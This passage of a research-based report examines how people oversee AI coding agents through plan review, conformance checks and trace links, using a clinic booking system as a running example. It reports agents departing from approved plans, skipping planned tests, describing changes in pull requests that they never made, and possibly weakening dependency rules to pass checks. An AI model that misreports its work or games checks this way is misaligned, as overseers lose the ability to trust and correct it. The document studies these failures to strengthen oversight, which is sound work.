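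Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its proposal would work. Judging the proposal is harder, especially when the relevant facts are outside the project. One interviewee's agent proposed a component that was unusable because of a network restriction mentioned only deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

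Frequent requests for confirmation can increase rubber-stamping, or approving something without really examining it. After many such requests, one interviewee got into the habit of answering "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" without questioning what the agent proposed.

### Treating the plan as the work

Developers also use plans to avoid reading code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

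The developers supervised agents in four ways. Before assigning a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, questioning its proposals and sometimes writing code to show what they wanted. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Finally, they reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most.

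To save time on that final review, several developers assumed that if the plan looked good, the agent had followed it and the code was good too. One said of the agent's work between request and result, "I don't care what it does in between". Another had adopted specification-driven development because criticising every step took too long, and wanted to write tasks that a model could "blindly follow".

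This shortcut fails whenever the agent departs from the plan. An interviewee in Felder and colleagues' study saw an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out of the code. Some developers in the Microsoft study didn't rely on the plan. One read and approved every line of code for serious work, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved.

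Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One said they usually had to accept the model's answers about a library they had never used. This is a particular problem when agents build whole systems, because few reviewers know every technology involved.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because agents produce more than anyone can follow. Their interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents. The interviews don't show how common each shortcut is, or how often it leads people to miss a mistake.

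### A plan format designed for reviewers

Felder and colleagues used their interviews to design Waypoint, an extension for a widely used code editor. With Waypoint, the agent writes its plan as a file in the project. The plan starts with the expected result, what is out of scope, and which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected or could not reach.

Each assumption in the plan has a label showing whether it is supported by the project's files, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing. If the project's files do not support an assumption, the plan must either link it to a later check or state what happens if it is false. For unusual decisions, the plan also gives the reason and the rejected alternatives.

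Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance criteria. Some give a command that the agent can run and the expected result. Others, such as whether a page looks right, need a person's judgment, and the agent is not allowed to mark those as complete. Waypoint hides details that only the agent needs, but the reviewer can open them.

This format covers most of what the clinic's good record of D1 contained, but the labels could still mislead. The project's configuration file supported assumption A1, that only one server runs, so Waypoint would label it as backed by evidence, and the plan would not have to state what happens if it is false. The reviewer would have to notice that the list of things the agent could not reach includes the hosting company's control panel.

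*A-SAW* (2026) proposes a workflow for writing architecture documents with an agent. The workflow marks whatever the agent could not establish and requires approval from two people: the architect who prepared the document, and a chief architect or the system's owner. The second person may know about a constraint that nobody has written down.

Waypoint also changes how reviewers object. In ordinary plan mode, they usually type into a chat and have to explain which part of the plan they mean. One interviewee had received a plan with several numbered lists that each started at 1, so "change step 3" would have been ambiguous. In Waypoint, a reviewer can select a passage and comment on it, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or add a criterion. The comment stays attached to the passage in the agent's next version, so the reviewer can see whether the revision addresses the comment.

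Any assumption or decision the reviewer does not reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this default because requiring a long series of confirmations could itself encourage rubber-stamping. The drawback is that an assumption the reviewer never read counts as accepted, just like one they checked.

### Waypoint compared with ordinary plan mode

To test the format, Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let people arrange the bookmarks in a list and pin some to the top. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and their agent's ordinary plan mode for the other, in varying order. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developers stopped planning when they believed the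 agent could build the feature reliably on its own.

| Measure | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Rounds of revision that participants started | 21 | 21 |
| All requests, questions and endorsements | 83 | 54 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 15 | 7 |
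| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Instructions about how the agent should run the session | 2 | 8 |

Participants made about 50% more requests with Waypoint than in plan mode, but review took more than twice as long. The times include waiting for the agent to revise the plan, so they overstate how long people spent reading. Eight of the 83 Waypoint items were only endorsements of a passage, and nobody made endorsements in plan mode.

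The change in what people asked for is more encouraging than the total number of requests. The share about behaviour and verification rose from 24% in plan mode to 42% with Waypoint. Such requests can change what the agent builds or how people check that it works, while requests about presentation mostly make the plan easier to read. But Felder and colleagues did not plant faults in the plans, so the counts do not show whether reviewers caught more of the agent's mistakes. Review also remained patchy, with no requests in seven of the 32 sessions.

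With Waypoint, participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes. Their average rating rose from 3.38 to 3.88 out of 5. They also felt more in control and better able to judge the plan's assumptions. After each session they took a three-question quiz from memory. Their scores did not differ significantly between the two methods, but 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

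The quiz may have missed a real improvement in understanding, because the group was small (sixteen people) and two of the three questions were about the existing code, not the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs to understand a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence, not the whole codebase. Still, the participants became more willing to authorise the work without measurably understanding it better. That is a reason for caution, since people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with explanations accepted more advice without becoming more accurate.

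### What happened to the reviewers' requests

Agents then built all 32 accepted plans without human intervention. Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents had followed the participants' requests that were included in those plans, counting only requests about behaviour, implementation choices or verification. They compared each request with the code, the tests and the record of what the agent did. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests from the Waypoint plans (94%) and 11 of 18 from the plan-mode plans (61%).

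In six of the seven failures in plan mode, the agent skipped tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery that the plan had included. For example, one participant's plan ended with comparing the result against every requirement, but the agent finished without doing so. In the seventh case, a participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan introduced a shared module. The agent created the module but connected it to only one place and changed the others individually.

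With Waypoint, one agent left out the screen for restoring items. Another set the order of a list using a mechanism the plan had explicitly ruled out.

The researchers' tests did not reveal any of this. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, and so did 16 that agents had built without a plan. In one plan-mode run, the agent finished the server code but left out the planned changes to the web and mobile apps, and the code failed an automatic check for mismatched data types. It still passed every behaviour test, because those tests covered the database and server functions but not what users see. Someone who approved the plan and then looked only at those test results would have thought the feature was finished.

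The difference between 94% and 61% is hard to attribute to better review. Reviewers asked for different things under the two methods, and some requests may have been easier to follow. Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against each criterion and record the evidence as it built, which alone could explain much of the improvement. The requests came from only 13 of the participants.

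The extra checking also made the work slower and more expensive. The average Waypoint implementation took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 in plan mode. Of the 210 criteria in the Waypoint plans, 49 still needed human judgment, and nobody evaluated them during the study.

Felder and colleagues chose features small enough for someone to review the whole plan in one session. A plan for a whole system would be much longer, and its reviewers might return to skimming. Fourteen of the 16 participants also had no more than five years' experience.

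### Plans that look right

An earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), tested more directly whether people recognise a flawed plan. It analysed results from 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, and carried out its actions in a simulation. Three of its six plans were flawed.

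The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plans, a second could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

Plans got slightly worse on average when people could edit them. Quality averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale in the groups that could not edit, and 3.6 or 3.7 in those that could. Most of the damage was to the correct plans, whose scores fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing clearly improved only one flawed plan, from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4. A software team that measures its plan reviews should therefore also count the defects that reviewers introduce.

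Editing didn't help people decide which plans to trust either. He and colleagues counted trust as "calibrated" if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted any other. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups. Since half of the original plans were correct, someone who trusted all of them would also have scored 50%. The results for individual tasks suggest that participants did roughly this. Their trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases for the originally correct plans, but in only 3% to 27% for the flawed ones.

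This measure is a little harsh. The flawed plan for paying the credit card bill led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was not unreasonable. A plan for two currency exchanges is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It put both exchanges in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so one exchange never happened. In the two groups that could not edit this plan, 89% and 80% of participants trusted it, but it never produced a correct result. The plan looked sensible, and its flaw depended on how the software would run it, much as D1's flaw depended on the number of servers.

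In another task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose a trip that didn't match the request, so a reviewer could not have prevented those failures by improving the plan. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, success rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the agent's actions.

The participants were not reviewing software, and experienced developers would probably recognise more flaws in a plan for a system they knew. But better models also write more convincing plans, so the remaining flaws may be harder to see. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", although a couple clearly needed more work. The professionals Felder and colleagues interviewed gave similar accounts.

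### What an approval rate can show

The number of plans engineers approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system that the software company Atlassian built into Jira, its work-tracking tool. HULA takes a task, lists the files it would change and describes the change to each. The engineer can edit the plan or ask for another version. Once the engineer approves it, HULA writes the code.

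| Stage over two months in 2024 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Engineers asked HULA for a plan | 663 |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 |
| Engineers approved the plan | 433 |
| HULA produced code | 376 |
| Engineers opened a pull request with the code | 95 |
| Engineers merged the pull request | 56 |

Engineers approved 433 of HULA's 527 plans (82%). Some of those plans may have been good from the start, and engineers may have corrected others before approving them. Some engineers may also have approved a doubtful plan to see what code it would produce, since they could abandon the result. Only a quarter of the tasks for which HULA produced code led to a pull request.

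Other results cast doubt on whether 82% of HULA's first drafts were sound. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA, 41% agreed that its planned changes matched the task description. In a separate test on 369 past tasks, without human help, HULA found an average of 30% of the files that needed to change. These figures cover different tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the approval rate, but they suggest that many plans needed correction. The approval rate does not show how often those plans were corrected.

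Two reviewers can approve the same share of plans but differ greatly in how many flawed ones they catch. Suppose 18 of 100 plans are flawed. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 18, while a careless one rejects 18 at random and catches about three of the flawed plans. Both approve 82%. A team could tell them apart by occasionally submitting plans with known faults and measuring how often each reviewer approves them.

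### Whether reviewers pay less attention over time

A reviewer who reads carefully in the first week may not do so after several months of acceptable work from an agent. The field data on this come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people on GitHub over about seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The study compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

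The approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to reduce their comments more. The pull requests did not get smaller, so size does not explain the trend. Approval of human developers' pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, which suggests that reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone.

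Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers look less closely after repeated good experiences. They argue that people who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, because a careful reviewer also has less to say when the code is better. The code may have improved, since the companies updated their agents during 2025, and the study did not measure its quality. Reviews also arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours rather than 3.9, but that wait includes time when nobody was looking at the pull request.

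*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no significant decline in four measures of how informative the comments were. The comments remained about as long, as technical, as varied in vocabulary and as likely to ask for something specific. A manager who read only a sample of them might therefore not notice that reviewers were leaving fewer comments.

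To counter habituation, the first study recommends rotating reviewers, giving work a second look after someone has approved a long run of it, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside the defects that appeared later. Teams could do the same with plans. For instance, after one person has approved 20 plans in a row, a colleague could review one of them without seeing the first person's comments. The run of approvals alone would not prove habituation, since all 20 plans might have been good. The study did not test whether these measures work.

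### Matching effort to risk

People will not read every plan closely, so a team can decide in advance which ones deserve the most attention. Felder and colleagues' interviewees already did this informally, often skipping planning for small changes and spending more time on large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. After the Waypoint comparison, 14 of the 16 participants said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, though one would still use ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

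Companies and researchers have begun to turn this habit into rules. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* advises teams to require approval for actions they can't cleanly undo. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a way to coordinate coding agents, likewise concentrates people's effort where the consequences are most serious.

It is harder to decide who or what should judge the risk. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check with them at key milestones, and another two wanted this only when something risky or unexpected happened. They then built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from the developer's past decisions when to ask. If a developer rejects several changes to a file, Hedwig asks more often about similar changes, and if the developer keeps approving them, it asks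 less often.

One test covered just 11 file changes and used an invented developer instead of real ones. When the invented developer was cautious, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a separate model marked as needing approval, plus two that it did not. Claude Code had the same preferences as written instructions and asked about only two of the four. When the invented developer was more relaxed, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

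An agent that learns from approvals could ask fewer questions of people who habitually approve without reading, which would reduce review where it was already weakest. Hedwig partly guards against this by letting developers set fixed limits that it enforces regardless of past approvals.

A team could set a similar limit for plans and require close review of any decision important enough to need a decision record. At the clinic, someone would have to open the hosting company's control panel before approving D1, even if the agent's last 50 plans had been fine.

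## Whether the code follows the approved design

Suppose the clinic's IT manager rejects D1, and the agent revises it to use a database constraint that allows only one active booking per slot. She approves the revision and the agent starts work. At this point, the agent could still write the lock it first proposed.

### Why an accepted plan does not bind the agent

An accepted plan enters the model's context as text, along with the request, the files the agent has opened and the output of each command. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such plans advisory because the software that runs the agent has no mechanism for enforcing them. The model chooses each action mainly from its current context and the latest results, so the plan may lose influence as file contents and error messages pile up.

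At the clinic, adding the database constraint might fail because two old bookings already share a slot. The quickest way for the agent to get past the error would be to go back to the lock.

But some departures are improvements. When the agent learns from the database about the two old bookings, it has information that nobody had when the IT manager approved the plan. A good engineer would add a step to sort out the old data, and the clinic would want the agent to propose one too.

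### How closely agents follow a procedure

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, across four models. The tasks were real bug reports from two standard collections, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They also tested seven variations: removing the plan, leaving out reproduction, leaving out validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a closing summary, moving reproduction after the patch, and repeating the standard plan every five steps.

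The researchers scored each run with four formulas:

coverage = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ planned phases

order = most phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order ÷ planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ all distinct phases, whether planned or performed

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The last formula is a geometric mean, so a low score on one measure pulls down the total. Suppose an agent finds the relevant code, patches it and stops. It has covered two of the four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Those two are in the right order, but the formula still divides by four, so order is also 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. Compliance is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

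An omitted phase therefore counts twice, and an extra step lowers the score even if it is useful. For example, an agent that completes all four phases in order and then runs the existing tests has a fidelity of 4 ÷ 5 and a compliance of 0.93.

| Model | Tasks solved with the standard plan | Average compliance when solved | When not solved | Typical departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | Also runs existing tests |
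| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | Skips reproduction, especially on easier tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | Skips or reorders phases |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | Skips or reorders phases, but adds almost nothing |

On SWE-bench Verified, plan compliance was significantly higher in successful runs only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, and the gap was small for both. The better evidence that plans help is that all four models solved fewer of the benchmark's tasks without one, including the DeepSeek models, which had followed the plan loosely.

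Each model also solved some tasks only without the plan. There were 96 of these in total, but only 31 remained after the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong and the model kept changing its patch to pass it.

Agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. A reviewer who approves a plan without a checking step may therefore discourage a check that the agent would otherwise have done. Part of the harm came from malformed commands, though, which are weak evidence about planning. DeepSeek-R1 issued them in 349 of its runs when the plan left out the reproduction phase.

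Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it is less clear that these reminders made them follow the plan. DeepSeek-V3's compliance rose by only 0.02, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.72 to 0.42 in unsuccessful runs. Liu and colleagues think reminders keep agents from doing irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated folders.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents spent much of their effort searching and patching, often without reaching validation. This comparison covers only 31 tasks because the researchers excluded those that no model could solve with the standard plan.

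The study measured whether agents followed a work procedure, not whether they carried out design decisions. The clinic's agent could complete all four phases in order, score 1.0 and still write the lock. The four models it tested are also no longer among the strongest, and current ones may follow plans more closely.

### Whether agents respect design decisions

Felder and colleagues came closer to measuring this in the Waypoint experiment by checking whether agents had followed reviewers' requests. In a larger test, *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,787 design constraints from past code-review discussions in six real projects and matched them to 495 reported issues. One constraint from Django, a web framework, was to catch only one specific error when locking a file. Agents caught a much broader class of errors, which could hide other failures.

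On the easier set of issues, agents' patches passed the tests at least 70% of the time, but between 36% and 43% of patches broke at least one constraint that applied to them. Passing the tests barely predicted whether a patch respected the constraints. Many of these constraints were never written down for the agents, so agents that broke them were not ignoring instructions.

The researchers then gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches, which is closer to working from an approved design. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37% to 31%, and no model got below 30%. Most models also passed fewer tests after revising. The exact rates are uncertain because three language models judged the violations by majority vote and agreed with human experts on about 81% of a sample. The results are also limited to models from 2025.

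### Comparing the intended and actual structure

People can check some parts of a design without reading all the code. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, introduced a way to compare an engineer's sketch of a system with its source code. The engineer draws the main parts as boxes and the expected connections as arrows. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code, such as which functions call which. The engineer then assigns files to boxes, and another tool compares the two sets of connections:

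agreements = connections in both the sketch and the code

divergences = connections in the code but not the sketch

absences = connections in the sketch but not the code

In one trial, a developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory studied an unfamiliar one, NetBSD, which had 250,000 lines of code. The developer needed only seven lines of instructions to assign the relevant files to boxes in the sketch. Within an hour, the developer had made several comparisons and found that the file system called the "pager", a call missing from the sketch. The developer concluded that this was a deliberate way to gain speed. A divergence can therefore mean that the sketch needs correcting.

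Murphy and colleagues also used the method to check code against designs. In a program with a layered architecture, they found a few calls that broke the layering. In a 6,000-line subsystem from an industrial partner, the code matched the design completely.

For the clinic, the comparison might look like this:

| Connection | In the approved design | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website to booking module | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
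| Booking module to database module | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Website to database module | No | Yes | Divergence: one page saves bookings directly |
| Reminder module to booking module | Yes | No | Absence: reminders still come from last night's copy of the calendar |

The IT manager could understand both problems without reading the code. She would still need someone to draw the intended structure and assign each file to the right part of it. If the agent did both after writing the code, its sketch could match its own mistakes.

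### Dependency rules as automatic tests

A team can also turn a single connection into a rule, such as "only the booking module may import the database module". An import is a statement that lets one file use another. A program can check the imports after every change and reject any change that breaks the rule. This check works no matter how much else the agent has read, unlike a sentence in a plan.

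An agent can also use the check while it works. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called CodeSpec, in which agents with automatic architecture checks passed 71.8% of complex tasks and agents with written specifications passed 43.8%. The checks gave agents repeated feedback, so the gain may come from extra chances to correct mistakes as well as from clearer rules.

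Some written rules cannot become checks of this kind. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that uses a coding agent to translate written instructions into programs. The system can test the direction of dependencies, look for circular ones and enforce boundaries between modules. For principles that depend on meaning, it writes guidance for a language model to apply instead.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found 357 sentences stating dependency rules in the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session, but could check only 176 of them against the code. Their checker also made mistakes. Of 51 rules it reported as broken from the start, people confirmed 33. In a sample of 40 rules it reported as intact, five had a violation it had missed.

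### What a dependency check misses

Suppose the clinic's agent fixes the website and the reminders but never adds the database constraint. The booking module still calls the database module as designed, and every other connection now matches the design too. But Ana and Ben can still both book 10:00 on Tuesday. Comparing the connections between modules cannot show whether the constraint exists, because the constraint is a rule inside the database.

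*Theory of Code Space* (2026) tests whether agents can discover architectural constraints, including one that data must pass through validation before it reaches a given module. Imports can show that a booking module has access to the validation code, but not that it runs that code before saving a booking.

To check the revised D1, the clinic needs a more specific test. A short script could query the live database for its constraints and fail if the one for slots is missing. It has to check the live database because the agent might write the constraint in a file and never apply it. Even if the constraint is applied, it might treat a cancelled booking as active and block a free slot, which only a test of the system's behaviour would expose.

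An experiment with generated systems suggests how much a structural check can miss. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the server side of a web application where users publish articles and comments. They kept the required behaviour the same while increasing the structural requirements. In the strictest version, agents had to arrange the code in four layers and use a particular database and a particular library to access it. A program scanned every import to check whether the layers depended on one another in the right direction.

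Among the more capable combinations of agent and model, the share of behaviour checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the loosest versions to the strictest. Structural violations explained little of this drop. Runs with violations scored zero, but ignoring that penalty changed no combination's score by more than 2.7 points. The researchers also classified two models' failed runs. About 71% were logic errors, where the server ran but behaved incorrectly. Structural violations made up 1% of one model's failures and none of the other's.

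So these agents could usually produce the required layers, and the import scan would have passed many programs that didn't work. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the experiment, so current agents' performance may drop less as requirements increase. But a dependency check would be no better at finding the logic errors that remain.

### Gradual departure from the architecture

A system can match its design at launch and depart from it over many small changes, which researchers call architectural erosion. Erosion is hard to measure because few projects record their intended architecture. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) therefore counts "smells", which are structural warning signs such as circular dependencies between modules. Ghimire and Damian report that this study found no change in the number of smells after Java projects adopted agents. That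 is mildly reassuring, but the clinic's website could write straight to the database without creating a smell.

Ghimire and Damian had a more direct measure, since the instruction files state what the developers intended. They split the checkable sentences into 184 separate rules from 115 projects. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The offending code was usually older than the project's first instruction file. One rule prohibited agents from importing a library that the project already imported in 107 places, so the existing code gave them 107 examples that contradicted the rule.

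New violations were rare. Among 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered, people confirmed 14 that broke a rule:

| Type of change | Changes | Confirmed violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With visible signs of a coding agent | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Other | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

The difference was not statistically significant. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would need about 54,000 changes. The second group may also include work by agents that left no trace. The median observation period was only 67 days, so the study is better at detecting sudden violations than slow erosion.

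Code can also deteriorate inside a module, where dependency rules and import checks don't detect it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend the same program repeatedly. In one example, a function by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds, and a standard count of the paths through it rose from 13 to 92. The agent handled seven options with nearly identical blocks instead of writing one shared function. This single example doesn't show how common such growth is.

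Later requests can also change the structure unintentionally. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the wording of a prompt led agents to build structurally different systems for the same task. Its own experiment found that the size of this effect depends on the architecture the agent is changing. A team therefore needs to repeat its conformance checks after each change, including small ones made without a plan.

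Teams don't always fix the violations they find. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. Architects often changed the model of the architecture instead of the code. Changing the model is sometimes right, as with the NetBSD file system, but an agent that can edit the dependency rules can also make a failing check pass by weakening the rule.

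### When the agent's description does not match its code

A reviewer who doesn't read the code may rely on the agent's description of what it changed. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

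The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45% of these, the main problem was that the description included a change the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes. A false claim is probably worse for a design reviewer than an omission, because it can make an approved decision look implemented.

The 1.7% figure probably misses many cases. It comes from an automatic score that compares the length of the description with the amount of code, checks whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, and looks for wording that suits the type of task. When the researchers tested the score on 600 pull requests that people had labelled, it found only 55% of the misleading ones. If the clinic's agent claimed to have added the slot constraint and had edited some database file, the description could easily score well.

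Other studies report more favourable results, but their measures have a similar weakness. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. On a similarity scale, agents did slightly better at describing individual steps (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly worse at summarising the whole pull request (0.86 against 0.88). A description and a code change that both concern preventing double bookings can be very similar in meaning even if the description specifies a constraint and the code uses a lock.

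Reviewers seemed to notice many of the serious mismatches. In Gong and colleagues' study, they accepted 28% of the pull requests that had them, compared with 80% of the rest. But those reviewers could see the code, and someone who reads only the plan and the closing description is less likely to notice a mismatch. At the clinic, that person should therefore run the script that lists the database's constraints.

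### When a departure should stop the work

Liu and colleagues argue that strict compliance with a plan is unnecessary and not always helpful, and that software could watch for harmful departures and respond with a reminder or a revised plan. A team still has to decide which departures a person should review. Stopping for every small change would encourage rubber-stamping, but an agent that never stops can end up building a different design from the one the team approved.

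A reasonable rule is that the agent needs renewed approval before it changes anything the reviewer relied on when approving the plan, including requirements, acceptance criteria, recorded decisions and their assumptions, and limits on scope. It should also stop before any unplanned action that would be hard to undo. It can depart from the plan in other ways if it records the changes.

| What the clinic's agent wants to do | Response | Why |
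|---|---|---|
| Use a lock because the database refused the constraint | Stop | It reverses the revised D1 |
| Delete one of the two old bookings that share a slot | Stop | A patient could lose an appointment |
| Test with 10 simultaneous requests instead of 100 | Stop | It weakens an acceptance criterion |
| Send error reports to an outside company | Stop | Patients' data could leave the clinic by a route nobody reviewed |
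| Split the booking module into two files | Continue and record it | The connections between modules stay the same |
| Run the existing tests as well as the new ones | Continue and record it | It adds a check without changing the design |

The last two rows depend on the details. Splitting the module needs approval if one of the new files bypasses the slot check, and running the existing tests needs approval if they send real text messages to patients.

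An instruction to stop is also just text in the model's context, so the team should enforce the most important stops with software, which would work even if the agent had lost track of the plan. The clinic could withhold permission to change the live database until the IT manager approves the exact command. It could also block any merge that breaks a dependency rule and require a person to approve changes to the rules.

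They would not catch every departure. An agent that uses a lock without touching the database or breaking a dependency rule would trigger none of them, and it may not recognise the departure. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to compare the finished system with each important decision. Trace links, which connect a decision to the code that implements it, can speed up this comparison.

When the agent stops, it should show the reviewer the approved decision, what it found, the change it proposes and any other decisions that depend on it. At the clinic, it would report the two old bookings and ask what to do about them. The receptionist could phone both patients and move one appointment, and the agent could then add the constraint as planned.

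## Tracing requirements and decisions to code

To check the revised D1, the clinic's IT manager has to know which part of the system implements it. She may also want to know whether the agent built anything nobody asked for. Trace links help with both. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) uses a standard definition of traceability, the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" forwards and backwards. With traceability, a reviewer can follow every requirement to the decisions, code and tests that fulfil it, and every piece of code back to a requirement or decision that explains why it exists.

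### A trace table for the booking system

Teams usually keep trace links in a table. As NASA's software handbook describes, a project fills in the columns from left to right as the work proceeds, and people can then read the rows in either direction. The clinic's table might look like this when the agent reports that it has finished:

| Requirement | Decision | Code or database change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
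| R1: no two patients may hold the same slot | D1, revised: a database constraint allows one active booking per slot | Database change 14 adds the constraint | 100 simultaneous requests for one slot leave exactly one booking |
| R2: cancelling an appointment frees the slot | D2: keep cancelled bookings but mark them inactive | Cancellation page | |
| R3: reminders must not reveal the reason for a visit | D3: use one standard wording for all reminders | | |
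| | | Error-reporting file | |

The row for R1 is complete, so the IT manager can find database change 14, which is a few lines long, and the test without searching the rest of the code.

R3 has no code, perhaps because the agent forgot it, so reminders may still include the type of appointment. R2 has code but no test, so nobody has shown that a cancelled slot becomes free again.

The error-reporting file is an orphan because no requirement or decision leads to it. The IT manager can tell the agent to remove it or add a requirement limiting which patient details the file may send outside the clinic. Other orphans are harmless, such as a file that formats dates for the whole system, so she should ask what a file does before anyone deletes it.

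NASA recommends tracing in both directions because this exposes designed functions that are missing from the code and code that isn't part of the design. In an example from *TraceDev* (2026), ChatDev, a system of cooperating agents, wrote code from a description of one task in a tourism system. The code seemed to follow the main steps but left out the condition that the agency must have logged in. Someone reading the code would have to notice that the check was missing. A trace table would show an empty cell for the condition, if the team had given it its own row.

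### What certification requires of aircraft software

Software for commercial aircraft has to meet a much stricter version of this under DO-178C, a standard published in December 2011. Its predecessor had been the main route to regulatory approval for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts compliance with DO-178C as evidence when it certifies an aircraft's software, according to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C*.

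DO-178C requires documented links from requirements to code. According to Jama Software, which sells tools for tracing these links, system requirements lead to high-level software requirements, which lead to the architecture, tests and low-level requirements. The low-level requirements lead to source code and more tests. For example, a system requirement might be that the aircraft warns the crew when it descends too fast near the ground. A high-level requirement would give the heights and speeds that trigger the warning. Low-level requirements would describe each calculation in enough detail for a programmer to write it, and every function in the code would trace back to one of them.

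The tests also come from the requirements. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that low-level requirements describe the software's intended behaviour, and test cases specify the boundaries and values to try. If testers worked from the code instead, they could easily copy its mistakes into the tests.

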